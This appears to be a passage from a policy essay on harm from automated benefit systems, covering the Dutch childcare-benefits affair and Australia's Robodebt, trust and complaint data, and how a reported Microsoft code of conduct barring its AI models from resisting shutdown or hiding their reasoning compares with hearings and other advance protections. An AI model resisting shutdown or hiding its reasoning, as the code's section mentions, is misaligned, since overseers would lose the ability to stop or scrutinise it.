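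When people withdraw from the state out of fear, errors can take longer to discover. If an agency investigates a fault only after 500 complaints, and one victim in ten complains, it will have made 5,000 wrong decisions by then. If fear cuts that to one in twenty, it will have made 10,000. People the state has already hurt are also likely to be among the first to face the next faulty system, because they are often still poor and dependent on the state.

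Other evidence suggests the opposite. Panteia found that benefit recipients' trust in the Dutch benefits agency was stable at slightly above neutral from 2021 to 2023, and that in 2024 they gave its performance the highest mark since measurement began in 2010. The number of families receiving childcare benefit rose from 665,000 in 2021 to 710,000 in 2024. In 2021, 3.4 percent of those entitled to the benefit did not claim it, the lowest rate among the four main benefits. Most of the unclaimed €1 billion was for other benefits, and non-claiming was especially common among self-employed people and pensioners, whom the scandal did not particularly affect.

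So people did not leave the benefit system in large numbers. But the trust figures cover only people who still receive benefits, which leaves out anyone too frightened to apply, and they begin after the scandal became public. I&O Research's *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties* (2021) found that the benefits affair had damaged public trust in government more than the handling of the pandemic or gas extraction in Groningen. Panteia reports that some recipients still do not dare to spend their benefit in case they have to pay it back.

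People also kept objecting. Objections to the benefits agency's decisions fell from 27,600 in 2021 to 17,000 in 2024, which could mean fewer mistakes or more people giving up, but objections about debt collection more than doubled over the same years, from 2,693 to 5,602. Harm can also lead people to campaign. Jenny Miller and Kathleen Madgwick, whose sons died after receiving Robodebt debts, were still petitioning parliament years later, and many of the Dutch families told the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen that they wanted to help improve youth care. In the 2021 survey, 59 percent of parents wanted to be able to trust the government again.

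It remains unclear whether victims vote less. Researchers would have to compare the turnout of recognised victims with that of similar parents whom the recoveries missed. Even a large effect would hardly show in an election result, because the parents whom the government has recognised make up only about a quarter of one percent of the Dutch population. Harm could plausibly reduce control over a faulty system by discouraging the complaints that expose it, but the link through elections is weak. The effect on elections would matter far more if wrong decisions reached a tenth of the population.

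### What a shutdown rule secures

Some current proposals for AI focus on keeping the power to stop it. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The code should guide the company's models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

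A rule like Microsoft's would not have shortened any of the three scandals. Nothing in Robodebt's software prevented anyone from switching it off; ministers and officials chose to keep it running. The Microsoft rule guards against systems that can obstruct the people in charge of them, a danger that was absent in 2016. Without such a rule, every other safeguard might fail. But it does not give benefit claimants the power to order a shutdown, nor does it oblige anyone who has that power to use it. It is also a company's policy for its own products, and the company can change that policy.

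Other rules protect the individual before a decision takes effect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone, though national law can create exceptions if it includes safeguards. The Robodebt royal commission similarly recommended against collecting a debt while someone disputes it.

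| Rule | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model must accept shutdown | Stopping, once somebody orders it | Past decisions, and who does the work afterwards |
| The model must not hide its reasoning | Some help with annulment, because a court can see why a decision went wrong | Whether anyone looks |
| No collection during a dispute | Annulment that comes close to restoration, because the state has not yet taken anything | People who never dispute, and the fear that a demand causes |
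| A hearing or human decision before a loss | Fewer losses that would need restoring, and part of recoverable control | Whether the official has the time and power to disagree |

Protecting people in advance makes deaths and evictions less likely, though no more reversible. This matters most where restoration is impossible. Advance protection also has limits that a shutdown rule lacks. An agency could give every claimant a fair hearing and still be unable to leave a supplier whose software ran its payments. *Goldberg* is also narrow, since six years later the Supreme Court declined to require the same kind of hearing before the government stops disability benefits.

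The two kinds of rule support each other in one respect. Officials who hold hearings and decide real cases every week stay able to do the work themselves. If the software proves faulty, a minister can order it shut down knowing that those officials can pay people the next morning.
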